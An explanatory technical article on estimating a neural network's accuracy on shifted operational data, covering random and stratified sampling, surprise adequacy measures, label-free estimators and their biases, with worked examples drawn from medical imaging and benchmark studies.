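# Estimating a neural network's accuracy in operation when its inputs differ from its training data

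## Operational accuracy and how operational inputs depart from training data

A deep neural network (DNN) is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules. Developers collect many inputs with their correct answers, such as scans with a diagnosis, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the answers. They then measure its accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on labelled examples that they held back from training. That figure estimates the network's accuracy on inputs like the training data. An organisation that uses the network elsewhere needs to know its accuracy on the organisation's own inputs, but usually has no correct answers to compare the predictions with.

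*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants a network to classify MRI scans as malignant or benign. A foreign provider trained the network on its own proprietary data, so the hospital has to check it against local patients and equipment. Collecting scans is fairly easy, but labelling them takes expert readers, laboratory tests and sometimes a biopsy. Labelling takes similar effort in other fields. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) studies networks that classify source code, where a security analyst may have to judge whether each piece of code is vulnerable.

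The hospital's pool of N unlabelled scans is its operational dataset. Operational accuracy, θ, is the share of inputs in actual use that the network predicts correctly. In practice, researchers compute it over the operational dataset, assuming that the pool resembles actual use. An input that the network gets wrong is a misprediction, or failure. The labelling budget, n, is the number of scans the hospital can label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used budgets of 50 to 200 on pools of 5,614 to 25,000 inputs in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. The provider may also supply a reference set, which is labelled data from the same source as the training data but held out from training.

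### Simple random sampling

The most direct method is to draw n scans at random, pay for their labels, and count how many the network got right. Let z equal 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a misprediction. The estimate is the average over the sample:

θ̂ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true value. Each draw is equally likely to select any scan in the pool, so the expected value of z is the share of correct predictions in the whole pool, which is θ. The mean of n such draws has the same expected value. This argument does not depend on how the network was trained, so the estimate is unbiased even if the network is overconfident, badly fitted or trained on a very different population.

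How far a single estimate strays from θ depends on the variance. Since z is always 0 or 1, z² equals z, and the variance of one draw is θ − θ², or θ(1−θ). Averaging n independent draws divides it by n:

Var(θ̂) = θ(1−θ) / n

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) gives this formula for draws with replacement, where the same scan can come up twice. Drawing without replacement multiplies the variance by (N−n)/(N−1). For 200 scans from a pool of 10,000, that factor is 0.98, so the variance falls by only about 2%.

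Suppose the true accuracy is 95% and the hospital labels 200 scans. The variance of the estimate is 0.95 × 0.05 / 200 = 0.0002375, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. About 95 in 100 such samples would give an estimate between 92% and 98%. That range is wide if the hospital needs to tell a 3% error rate from a 7% one. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 800 labels. With 30 labels it is about 4 points, and Li and colleagues warn against the common belief that any sample above 30 is large enough.

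Most of this labeling effort also goes to inputs the network already gets right. At 95% accuracy, about 190 of the 200 labels belong to correct predictions and 10 to failures. Guerriero and colleagues regard this as the main inefficiency of testing on a sample chosen only to be representative. Other sampling schemes try to do better with the same number of labels. They can be compared by their variance ratio, which is the variance of a scheme's accuracy estimate divided by the variance under simple random sampling. A ratio of 0.5 means that the scheme needs about half as many labels for the same precision.

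Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) faced a problem close to the hospital's in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, which evaluated a Google network that screens retinal photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes. About once a quarter they drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the network, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. For severe disease, the 4,537 images from the largest partner, Aravind Eye Hospitals, gave a sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the network finds) of 97.0% and a specificity (the share of other cases that it correctly clears) of 96.4%. The 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 92.6% to 99.2%, much wider than the one for specificity, because the graders found severe disease in only 146 images. The study kept only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, and excluding the rest can bias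 the estimates even though the images were drawn at random. If the excluded images were also harder for the network, which seems likely, the figures are somewhat too high.

### Three kinds of shift

Researchers usually describe the difference between training and operational data in terms of an input x and its correct label y.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. This may do little harm if the training data included enough older patients, but if it included none, there is no guarantee of how well the network will perform on them.

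In label shift, the proportions of the classes, P(y), change while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but look the same on a scan. Suppose a network is right on 98% of benign scans and 80% of malignant ones at both hospitals. Its overall accuracy is 96.2% if 10% of the scans are malignant but 90.8% if 40% are, even though its accuracy on each class is unchanged.

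In concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes, so P(y|x) is different. Butler and colleagues mention sepsis, whose criteria changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so the same patient record could be labelled differently afterwards. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point to clinical centres that use slightly different grading scales. Concept shift is particularly hard to handle without labelling new data, because the scans can look exactly as before.

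A change of equipment is hard to classify in this scheme. Zhang and colleagues count blur and noise as covariate shift, which is reasonable because a blurred digit is still the same digit. But Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that is transferred to a hospital with different monitoring devices. The same patient produces different readings there, so a given reading no longer implies the same diagnosis. The investigators in the story reweight the data to allow for the changed mix of inputs, but this barely helps because the devices need calibration.

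In practice, several shifts also tend to occur at once. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested networks trained on mammograms from Duke University on images from Emory University, among other data. Emory's patients were younger, and fewer of its cases were malignant (27 of 103, against 36 of 78 in Duke's test set). All of Emory's images came from Hologic machines, while most of Duke's came from GE machines. One radiologist had labelled the Duke images, and several had labelled Emory's. The study measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The main network's AUC for the shape of a lesion's margin fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory. Its AUC for malignancy fell from 0.84 to 0.74, but the samples were small and the intervals overlap.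 Labelling margins requires judgement, so part of the larger drop may come from the labelling rather than the network. With so many differences at once, the study could not attribute the loss to any one of them.

### Confidence and representation

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The layers between the input and the network's output are the hidden layers.

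A classifier's final layer produces one number per class, and these numbers add up to 1. Given a scan, the output might be 0.97 for benign and 0.03 for malignant. The network then predicts benign, and its confidence is 0.97, the highest class probability. This confidence can be read as a 97% chance of being right if the network's training fits the setting where the hospital uses it, a condition that Li and colleagues stress. Testing is done because the network might predict poorly in operation, and when it does, its confidence values are not trustworthy either.

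In one extreme experiment, they created a concept shift by training a network on handwritten digits with the labels of the eights and zeros swapped, then running it on ordinary digits. It classified 79.5% of them correctly. Eights and zeros make up about a fifth of the digits, so it must have got nearly all of those wrong. The network had learned the wrong labels in the same way as the right ones, so there is no reason to expect its confidence to be lower on eights and zeros.

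The representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces in a chosen layer, often the last hidden one. For the hospital's network, this is a list of perhaps hundreds of numbers per scan, from which the final layer computes its class scores. These numbers can serve as coordinates, so that scans the network processes similarly are close together even if their pixels differ considerably. Li and colleagues expect the representation to remain more reliable than the prediction when conditions change, because developers often adapt a network to a new task by retraining only its final layer. This practice gives their view some support, but it does not show that the representation separates correct predictions from wrong ones in a new hospital. If the network did not learn to detect some feature of the local scans during training, two scans that differ in that feature may well have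 nearly the same coordinates.

Both quantities can be obtained for every scan in the pool with almost no effort. So can surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual an input's activations are compared with those of the training data. Any such quantity believed to track mispredictions can serve as a proxy variable, which the sampling literature calls an auxiliary variable.

### What a random sample does not cover

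Two separate gaps can make an accuracy figure wrong. One is between the training data and the operational dataset. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a network that had been developed in Singapore with retinal images taken through dilated pupils. The test images came from field workers in India, who used handheld cameras and did not dilate the pupils. Across 20,489 eyes, the network found about 63% of those that needed referral. A hospital that relied on accuracy from the provider's reference set could miss such a weakness. A random sample of the hospital's own images would reveal it, because the labeled images would come from those the network has to grade. Simple random sampling therefore removes this source of error from the accuracy estimate, although the network itself performs no better.

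The other gap is between the operational dataset and the inputs that arrive later. Random sampling does not protect against it. Even if the hospital labelled every scan in its pool and knew the pool's θ exactly, it would have no measurements from next year's scans. Guerriero and colleagues note that when conditions drift after release, a sample that faithfully represents the old conditions can overestimate the accuracy users experience.

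A change of scanner can abruptly reduce a network's accuracy. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set the decision threshold of a breast cancer network on images from one maker's scanners and then applied it to images from another's. They measured performance by Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On one new scanner the index was 0.295, and it rose to 0.651 after they realigned the network's scores. The network could still rank cases well, but the old threshold was wrong for the new scanner's scores. In a simulation, a software update that only sharpened the images immediately upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats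 a new scanner model as a major change that calls for comprehensive re-validation.

This gap can come from how the pool is collected as well as from the passage of time. In Li and colleagues' example, the hospital fills its pool by scanning patients and volunteers. Volunteers are probably healthier than the people doctors will later send for scans, so the pool may contain too few malignant cases from the start. A random sample from such a pool has the same bias. Repeating the sampling at intervals, as Brant and colleagues did, at least includes later inputs.

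### Choosing inputs to label and replacing labels

Confidence, representations and other products of training can enter an accuracy estimate in two quite different roles.

Confidence scores can guide the choice of which inputs to label. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) describes a family of methods that do this. A hospital might, for example, select low-confidence scans more often than others, have experts label them, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven selection. This requires a probability sample, in which every scan had a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the hospital labelled only the 200 least confident scans, and low confidence tends to accompany errors, the share of correct predictions would underestimate the network's accuracy. Weighting could not correct this, because the other scans had no chance of selection.

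The same signals can also replace labels entirely. A label-free estimator estimates operational accuracy without labelling any operational input. The simplest one uses the network's average confidence over the whole pool as its estimate of accuracy.

If a misleading signal is used only to choose which scans experts label, and the sample is properly weighted, it makes the accuracy estimate less precise without biasing it. The expert labels still determine which predictions are correct, and the weights compensate for the uneven selection. Using the same signal in place of labels biases the estimate, and collecting more unlabelled scans does not reduce the bias.

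If a network's confidence averages 96% but it is right on 85% of scans, using average confidence as a label-free estimate of accuracy gives a figure 11 points too high, whether the pool holds a thousand scans or a million. A label-free estimator therefore needs an assumption about how the operational data differ from the training data. *A generalized approach to label shift (2025)* states that data from the source alone do not permit inferences about the target, and that the usual remedy is to assume either covariate shift or label shift. Castro and colleagues add that performance in the new setting can be arbitrarily poor if nothing can be assumed about the difference.

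## How errors near and far from the training data distort an estimate

Many estimators assume that a network does well on inputs that resemble its training data and worse on unfamiliar ones. Surprise adequacy measures how unfamiliar an input is. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposed it for judging test sets, on the view that a good set should include inputs at many levels of surprise. Other researchers have since used it as a proxy for mispredictions, and sometimes as a substitute for labels.

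### Two measures of surprise

Both measures compare a new input's activations with those of the training inputs. The tester first runs every training input through the network and stores the activations from one layer or from all layers. The tester then runs the new input x to get its activation vector, α(x), which has the same length as each stored vector.

The likelihood version, LSA, measures how rare such a vector is among the stored ones. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped bump over each stored vector and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new vector's position. The average is high where training vectors are crowded and low where they are sparse. LSA is the negative logarithm of this density:

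f̂(x) = (1/|T|) Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f̂(x)

Here T is the set of training inputs xᵢ, |T| is their number, and K is the bump. A density of 0.05 gives an LSA of about 3.0, and a density of 0.0005 gives about 7.6. For classifiers, Kim and colleagues include only the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as the new input, since a scan can be unusual among benign scans without being unusual among all scans. They also restrict LSA to one layer and drop neurons whose activations hardly vary, because it would otherwise take too much computation.

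The scale of LSA differs greatly between networks, so an LSA of 300 has no general meaning. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, an extended version of the work, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) used a range of −180 to 2,000 for one network and −200 to 400 for another.

The distance version, DSA, applies only to classifiers. It takes three steps:

1. Among the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as x, find the one whose activations are closest to those of x. Call it x_a, and call the distance between them dist_a.
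2. Starting from x_a, not from x, find the closest training input that the network assigns to any other class. Call it x_b, and call the distance from x_a to x_b dist_b.
3. Divide: DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the network classifies a new scan with activations (9, 7) as benign. The closest training scan that it also classifies as benign is at (5, 4), so dist_a is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The closest training scan to that benign neighbour that the network classifies as malignant is at (13, 10), so dist_b is √(8² + 6²) = 10. The DSA is 5/10, or 0.5. A scan 12 units from the same benign neighbour would have a DSA of 1.2.

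Kim and colleagues wanted DSA to reflect how close an input is to the boundary between classes, but it does so only roughly because it does not depend on the direction in which the input departs from its neighbour. A second scan at (1, 1) is also 5 units from the benign training scan at (5, 4). If that is its closest benign neighbour, its DSA is also 0.5, even though it is 15 units from the malignant training scan and the first scan is only 5 units from it.

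### Evidence that surprising inputs fail more often

To test whether surprise is linked to errors, Kim and colleagues sorted test images by surprise and measured accuracy on growing sets. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which their network was 99.31% accurate, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes on which another network was 82.27% accurate. When they started with the least surprising images, accuracy fell as they added more surprising ones. In the 2023 version, they found the same trend on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

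This trend allows many exceptions. The digit network got about 69 of 10,000 test images wrong. Even if all 69 were in the more surprising half, the network would still be right on 98.6% of that half.

The choice of layer also matters. Kim and colleagues tested this on a different task, telling ordinary test images from adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. On CIFAR-10, the AUC of DSA (where 0.5 is chance) against Carlini and Wagner's attack rose from 0.79 in the first layer to 0.95 in the last hidden layer. Against the fast gradient sign method, it peaked at 0.83 in an early layer and was 0.70 in the last hidden layer. They concluded in 2018 that DSA benefits from a deep layer, but when they repeated the comparison on more networks for the 2023 paper, the deepest layer was best in only 17 of 57 cases. The last hidden layer remains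 a common choice, but there is little reason in these results to think it is the best one. The results also come from adversarial examples, which may differ from the errors a hospital would meet.

Retraining adds further variation. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same digit network 100 times, with only random influences differing between runs. The AUC of LSA for detecting adversarial images ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across the trained networks, while the AUC of DSA varied less.

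### Using surprise to skip labels

Kim, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, tried surprise on an industrial problem at Hyundai. The company's segmentation network assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as road, lane or vehicle. People label such images by colouring in each region. Kim and colleagues estimated that this costs roughly 300 to 600 dollars per second of video at Google Cloud's public prices.

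LSA was too slow for this much data, so the team introduced a version that uses the Mahalanobis distance. It summarises the stored activations of each class by their mean μ and covariance matrix S, and measures how far a new vector is from the mean, allowing for how much the training vectors vary in that direction:

MDSA(x) = √[(α(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (α(x) − μ)]

This processed about 55,000 pixels per second, against 249 for LSA, and ranked images almost identically.

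The study measured segmentation quality by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Across 2,186 test images, the rank correlation between MDSA and this score was −0.72 for road, −0.61 for road markers, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes, so more surprising images tended to have worse segmentations. The most surprising images showed complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising were mostly empty road.

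Kim and colleagues then simulated leaving the least surprising images unlabelled and counting the network's output on them as correct. When half of the images were left unlabelled, fewer than 5% of those scored below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markers. If a score of 0.5 is good enough, this method would overestimate the share of acceptable images by less than 2.5 percentage points, which many developers would accept to halve the labelling cost. Stricter thresholds gave larger errors.

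The method counts every skipped image as correct, so it can overestimate accuracy but not underestimate it. The size of the overestimate depends on how many of these unsurprising images the network gets wrong, which could be measured in the study only because all the images were labelled. The study suggests a pilot for each new network, but a pilot on last year's images would not reveal an increase in such errors after, say, a change of camera.

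### Near and far, correct and wrong

An input can be near the training data or far from it, and in either case the network may be right or wrong. For the hospital that wants to classify MRI scans, the four cases might look like this:

| | Correct prediction | Misprediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | A benign scan much like the benign training scans | A malignant scan whose activations match those of benign training scans |
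| **Far** | A scan from an unfamiliar machine that the network still classifies correctly | A scan with movement blur that the network misclassifies |

If an estimator treats distance from the training data as a sign of failure, wrong predictions on nearby inputs bias its accuracy estimate upward, and correct predictions on distant inputs bias it downward.

One cause of near mispredictions is a conflicting label. Guerriero and colleagues point out that an operational input may be very similar to training inputs but have a different correct label, which makes distance a poor guide to errors. Concept shift can produce many such inputs at once. In Li and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels, an ordinary handwritten eight looked just like the eights in the training data, so its distance should have been small, but the network had learned to classify it as a zero.

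An overfitted network has adapted too closely to accidental details of its training examples. Guerriero and colleagues note that overfitting can also cause mispredictions with high confidence, and that bias in the training set can distort confidence.

An input can also produce activations typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe such errors as a blind spot of their own detector, though they consider them only a subset of the hard cases that arise naturally. In an artificial example from the 2018 surprise study, images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack were less surprising than ordinary test images in the last hidden layer of the digit network, where the AUC of LSA was only 0.38. In the first layer the AUC was 0.99, so the altered images were clearly unusual there, but by the last hidden layer they resembled typical members of a class.

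Some near errors are harder to detect with DSA because it groups training inputs by the network's predictions and ignores their correct labels. If the network classifies a malignant training scan as benign, that scan becomes a benign reference point, and a similar malignant scan at the hospital gets a low DSA and the same wrong prediction. Weiss and colleagues note that an input close to a noisy training example also counts as unsurprising, because DSA relies on distances to single points.

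The network's confidence usually doesn't reveal these errors either. The final layer calculates the class scores from the last hidden layer's activations, so if a malignant scan has nearly the same activations there as the benign training scans, it gets nearly the same scores. The network is then confident that the scan is benign, and the distance is small too. Low surprise and high confidence together are therefore less reassuring than two independent signals would be. Measuring distance in an earlier layer may help if the input's activations are unusual there, as they were for the altered digits. It cannot help with a conflicting label, because the scan may look exactly like a training scan.

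### The error from carrying accuracies over

An exact formula gives the effect of these cases on an estimate. Suppose an estimator sorts inputs into bins, such as near and far from the training data, and measures the network's accuracy in each bin on the reference set. It then averages these accuracies, weighting each by the bin's share of the operational dataset. Label-free estimators such as Aries take this general approach.

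Let P_op(b) be the share of operational inputs in bin b, a_ref(b) the accuracy in that bin on the reference set, and a_op(b) the accuracy there in operation. The estimate and the true operational accuracy are:

θ̂ = Σ P_op(b) a_ref(b)

θ = Σ P_op(b) a_op(b)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the error:

θ̂ − θ = Σ P_op(b) [a_ref(b) − a_op(b)]

The estimator takes the shares of near and far inputs from the unlabelled pool, so a change in those shares causes no error. This is its advantage over reusing the reference accuracy. Suppose the provider's reference set is 95% near scans, with 98% accuracy, and 5% far scans, with 70% accuracy, which gives an overall accuracy of 96.6%. At the hospital, 60% of scans are near and 40% are far, so the estimate is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.8%.

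That figure is right if the accuracy within each bin is the same at the hospital. The table shows what happens if the accuracy differs.

| At the hospital | Near accuracy | Far accuracy | True accuracy | Error of the 86.8% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accuracies carry over | 98% | 70% | 86.8% | 0 |
| Near accuracy is lower | 90% | 70% | 82.0% | 4.8 points too high |
| Far accuracy is lower | 98% | 40% | 74.8% | 12.0 points too high |
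| Far accuracy is higher | 98% | 95% | 96.8% | 10.0 points too low |
| Near is lower, far is higher | 90% | 82% | 86.8% | 0 |

A modest drop in accuracy on near scans matters because there are so many of them. In the last row, the estimator's accuracies for both bins are wrong, but the errors cancel, so a one-off check of overall accuracy would not reveal them. If the share of far scans later fell to 10%, the estimate would rise to 95.2% while the true accuracy was 89.2%.

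Covariate shift can change the accuracy within a bin even though the correct label for each scan stays the same. The provider's far bin might contain mostly blurred scans, and the hospital's mostly clear scans from an unfamiliar machine. Both kinds are far from the training data, but the network may classify the second much more accurately. Narrower bins help only if the network is about equally likely to be right on each input within a bin.

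Narrower bins also contain fewer reference inputs. If the provider's far bin holds only 20 labelled scans, the standard error of its 70% accuracy is about 10 points. With 40% of the hospital's scans in that bin, this adds about 4 points of standard error to the estimate. More reference scans would reduce that uncertainty but not the bias from using the wrong population.

The same bins don't distort the estimate in this way if experts label a random sample of the hospital's scans from each bin, because those labels give a direct estimate of a_op(b).

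### How well distance predicts failure

Whether a network is less accurate on inputs far from its training data depends on the network and the data. Guerriero and colleagues examined this when evaluating DeepEST, a method for sampling likely failures. They fitted logistic curves to fully labelled test sets of 10,000 images each, to estimate the probability of a misprediction at each value of confidence, LSA or DSA.

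On MNIST, where the network was 99.05% accurate, the probability of failure rose sharply beyond a DSA of about 0.9 and an LSA of about 300. (Their paper describes DSA only as a distance to the training data, but they computed it with the original authors' scripts, so 0.9 should be the ratio defined above.) On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the networks were 93.59% and 70.48% accurate, neither measure separated failures well from correct predictions, and the DSA curve for CIFAR-10 was nearly flat.

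On CIFAR-100, even confident predictions were often wrong. Guerriero and colleagues suggest that the training and test data may differ greatly. They also mention overfitting as a possible cause, which seems at least as likely because both sets of data come from the same benchmark.

Guerriero and colleagues call the belief that distant examples are more likely to fail "not an absolute truth", and their results support that caution. A cut-off of 0.9 would be useful for the digit network but almost useless for the CIFAR-10 one, and a tester could not tell which situation applied without some labels. In DeepSample, their later family of sampling methods, they still expect higher surprise to go with a higher probability of failure, which is a reasonable starting point for choosing what to label.

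In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) ran a broader test, with 100 separately trained networks for each dataset. They ordered the test inputs from most to least surprising and measured how early the failures appeared. A random order scores about 50%. A perfect order scores close to 100% when failures are rare, but only 85% when 30% of inputs fail, so the fairest comparison is between methods on the same data. In the table below, the second figure in each cell is for a test set that also includes corrupted inputs, such as noisy images or text with typing errors.

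| Dataset | DSA | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 92.5% / 69.7% | 98.2% / 88.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 76.7% / 71.5% | 86.4% / 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 61.2% / 57.9% | 70.8% / 68.8% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 66.2% / 65.2% | 73.5% / 68.9% |

DSA beat a random order in every case, including on the reviews, where the network was a transformer, the design behind current language models. Confidence always did better than DSA and takes far less computation. LSA did no better than chance on CIFAR-10, scoring 49.8%, or 47.3% with corrupted images. On the digits, adding corrupted images cut DSA's score by almost 23 points, so a good result on data like the training set may be a poor guide to results on shifted data.

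Distance from the training data can help identify errors on photographs too. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and measured each test image's distance from the average activations of its predicted class. This distance ranked errors above correct predictions with an AUC of 0.82, well above chance but below the 0.92 achieved by confidence. Adding the distance to a simple combination of confidence and a related score lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.88. This was a single run on data without any shift, but it suggests that the poor separation in the DeepEST study came partly from the particular network and measure.

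For newer networks on shifted data, the most informative results are those of Shin and Kim. They tested networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, on 77 shifted test sets that included corruptions, artistic renditions and naturally difficult photographs. They did not test LSA or DSA, but two of their measures are close relatives. One is a Mahalanobis distance. The other, Trust Score, compares an input's distance from its predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class, much as DSA weighs one distance against another. These are average AUCs for ranking errors:

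| Network | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest training examples | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

An AUC of 0.42 means that the vision transformer's errors tended to be nearer to the training data than its correct predictions were, so an estimator that assigned a lower accuracy to farther inputs would have tended to rank them in the wrong order. The same distance worked fairly well on the other two networks. Trust Score worked on all three, though never better than confidence. Its results give some reason to prefer measures that compare classes, as DSA does, to plain distance.

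According to Shin and Kim, most distance measures capture how well separated the classes are, which the network's confidence already reflects. Their detector removes the main directions of variation from the activations, measures distance in what remains, and combines that distance with confidence. This raised the average AUC by less than 0.01 on each of the three networks.

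## Choosing inputs to label by confidence or by hidden-layer activations

The precision gained by choosing inputs by confidence or activations depends on how well these track mispredictions and on how the tester divides up the labels. Li and colleagues developed one method based on confidence and another based on the last hidden layer. The confidence method needed well under half as many labels as simple random sampling on networks that suited the operational data, but about three times as many on networks trained with some labels swapped.

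### Conditioning on a proxy

A simple random sample of the hospital's scans may, by chance, contain too many easy or hard ones. If the hospital can first sort its pool into easier and harder groups, it can remove this source of chance by fixing the number of scans it samples from each group. Statisticians call this method stratified sampling and the groups strata.

The law of total variance gives the size of the gain. As before, z is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a misprediction. G is the group that a scan belongs to:

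Var(z) = E[Var(z | G)] + Var(E[z | G])

The first term is the average variance within the groups, and the second is the variance between the groups' accuracies. The error of a simple random sample includes both. If the hospital draws from each group in proportion to its size, only the first term remains.

Suppose the hospital sorts its scans by confidence, and the network is right on 99% of the most confident 80%, on 90% of the next 10%, and on 60% of the last 10%. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%, so the variance of a single random draw is 0.942 × 0.058 = 0.0546. The average variance within the groups is 0.8 × 0.0099 + 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.0409. The variance ratio is 0.75, so 150 labels drawn from the groups in proportion to their size give the same precision as 200 random ones.

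This saving is modest even though confidence separates groups with accuracies as different as 99% and 60%. Within the least confident group, confidence does not distinguish the 60% of predictions that are correct from the 40% that are wrong, so most of the variance remains. The variance would approach zero only if the predictions in nearly every group were all correct or all wrong.

The hospital can save more by taking extra labels from groups where the outcome is less certain. Let P_j be group j's share of the pool, n_j the number of labels it receives, θ̂_j the network's accuracy on those labelled scans and σ_j² the variance of z within the group. Then:

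θ̂ = Σ P_j θ̂_j

Var(θ̂) = Σ P_j² σ_j² / n_j

Li and colleagues mistakenly omit the factors P_j² and 1/n_j from the variance formula. Botev and Ridder include them in *Variance Reduction* and minimise the variance by dividing the labels so that n_j is proportional to P_j σ_j. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the example, it gives the three groups about 50%, 19% and 31% of the labels and reduces the variance ratio to 0.46. But σ_j depends on the accuracy within each group, which the hospital does not know before labelling. Botev and Ridder note that testers usually estimate σ_j from a pilot run.

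### Confidence-based stratified sampling

Li and colleagues' first method, confidence-based stratified sampling (CSS), uses the same three groups as the example: the most confident 80% of the operational dataset, the next 10% and the least confident 10%. They chose these group sizes through pilot experiments. The groups receive 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels, so a hospital labelling 200 scans would take 40, 80 and 80 from the three groups.

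Without the weights P_j, the estimate would be the fraction of labelled scans predicted correctly. With the accuracies above, that fraction would average 79.8%, because 80% of the labelled scans come from the least confident fifth of the pool. Multiplying each group's accuracy by its share of the pool, P_j, brings the average estimate back to 94.2%.

Li and colleagues tested CSS on handwritten digits from MNIST with LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, three small networks of increasing size. For each of 30 sample sizes from 35 to 180, they drew 50 samples and compared the mean squared error of the estimates with that of simple random sampling. They then repeated the test with three networks they had trained after swapping the labels of two digits.

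| Training labels | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Variance ratio of CSS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (LeNet-1) | 93.1% | 0.379 |
| Correct (LeNet-4) | 96.8% | 0.372 |
| Correct (LeNet-5) | 98.7% | 0.198 |
| 8 and 0 swapped | 79.5% | 3.263 |
| 7 and 1 swapped | 77.3% | 3.836 |
| 9 and 3 swapped | 79.1% | 2.919 |

The variance formula explains both halves of the table. If all of LeNet-5's errors were among the least confident 10% of digits, the network would be wrong on 13% of that group. The formula would then give a ratio of 0.22, close to the measured 0.198.

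Now suppose that confidence says nothing about errors. Every group then has the same accuracy as the whole pool, and the same variance σ² = θ(1−θ). The variance of the estimate is:

Var(θ̂) = (σ²/n) × (0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4) = 3.25 σ²/n

Simple random sampling has a variance of σ²/n, so the ratio is 3.25. The most confident group contributes 3.2 of this because it holds 80% of the inputs but receives only 20% of the labels, so each of its labels represents four times as many inputs as a label in a random sample.

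The ratio can exceed 3.25 if failures are more common among confident predictions. For the network trained with 7 and 1 swapped, it would be 3.71 if every failure were in the most confident group. The measured ratio was 3.836, and chance could explain the difference, so that network probably made most of its errors with high confidence.

CSS remains unbiased throughout, so it loses only precision. If its variance is 3.25 times that of random sampling, a hospital would need 650 labels chosen by CSS to match the precision of 200 chosen at random. With 200 labels and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error would be 2.8 percentage points with CSS, compared with 1.5 with random sampling.

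The hospital might not notice this loss from its own sample. If the network is right on 99% of the most confident scans, a sample of 40 of them contains no failure about two times in three. The hospital would then estimate the network's accuracy on that group as 100% and, using the standard formula, the group's contribution to the error as zero. If the sample does include one failure, the estimate for the whole pool falls by 2 points.

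### Confidence or allocation?

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to unreliable confidence scores, but how poor they are also depends on how the tester divides the labels among groups. The table below gives the variance ratios for the hospital's three groups under different divisions of 200 labels.

| Labels from the three groups | Accuracies of 99%, 90% and 60% | Same accuracy in every group |
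|---|---|---|
| 160, 20, 20 (proportional) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 40, 80, 80 (CSS) | 0.73 | 3.25 |
| 100, 38, 62 (Neyman, for these accuracies) | 0.46 | 1.36 |

In this example, the CSS setting is barely better than proportional allocation when confidence is informative and far worse when it is not. The setting suits a network such as LeNet-5, whose confident predictions were almost never wrong. In the example, the network fails on only 1% of the most confident group, but that group accounts for nearly four fifths of the estimate's variance.

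*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) recommends proportional allocation for this reason. When the groups are large, the variance of its estimate is never higher than that of simple random sampling, even if the grouping is useless. Neyman allocation has no such guarantee when the tester has to guess the variances.

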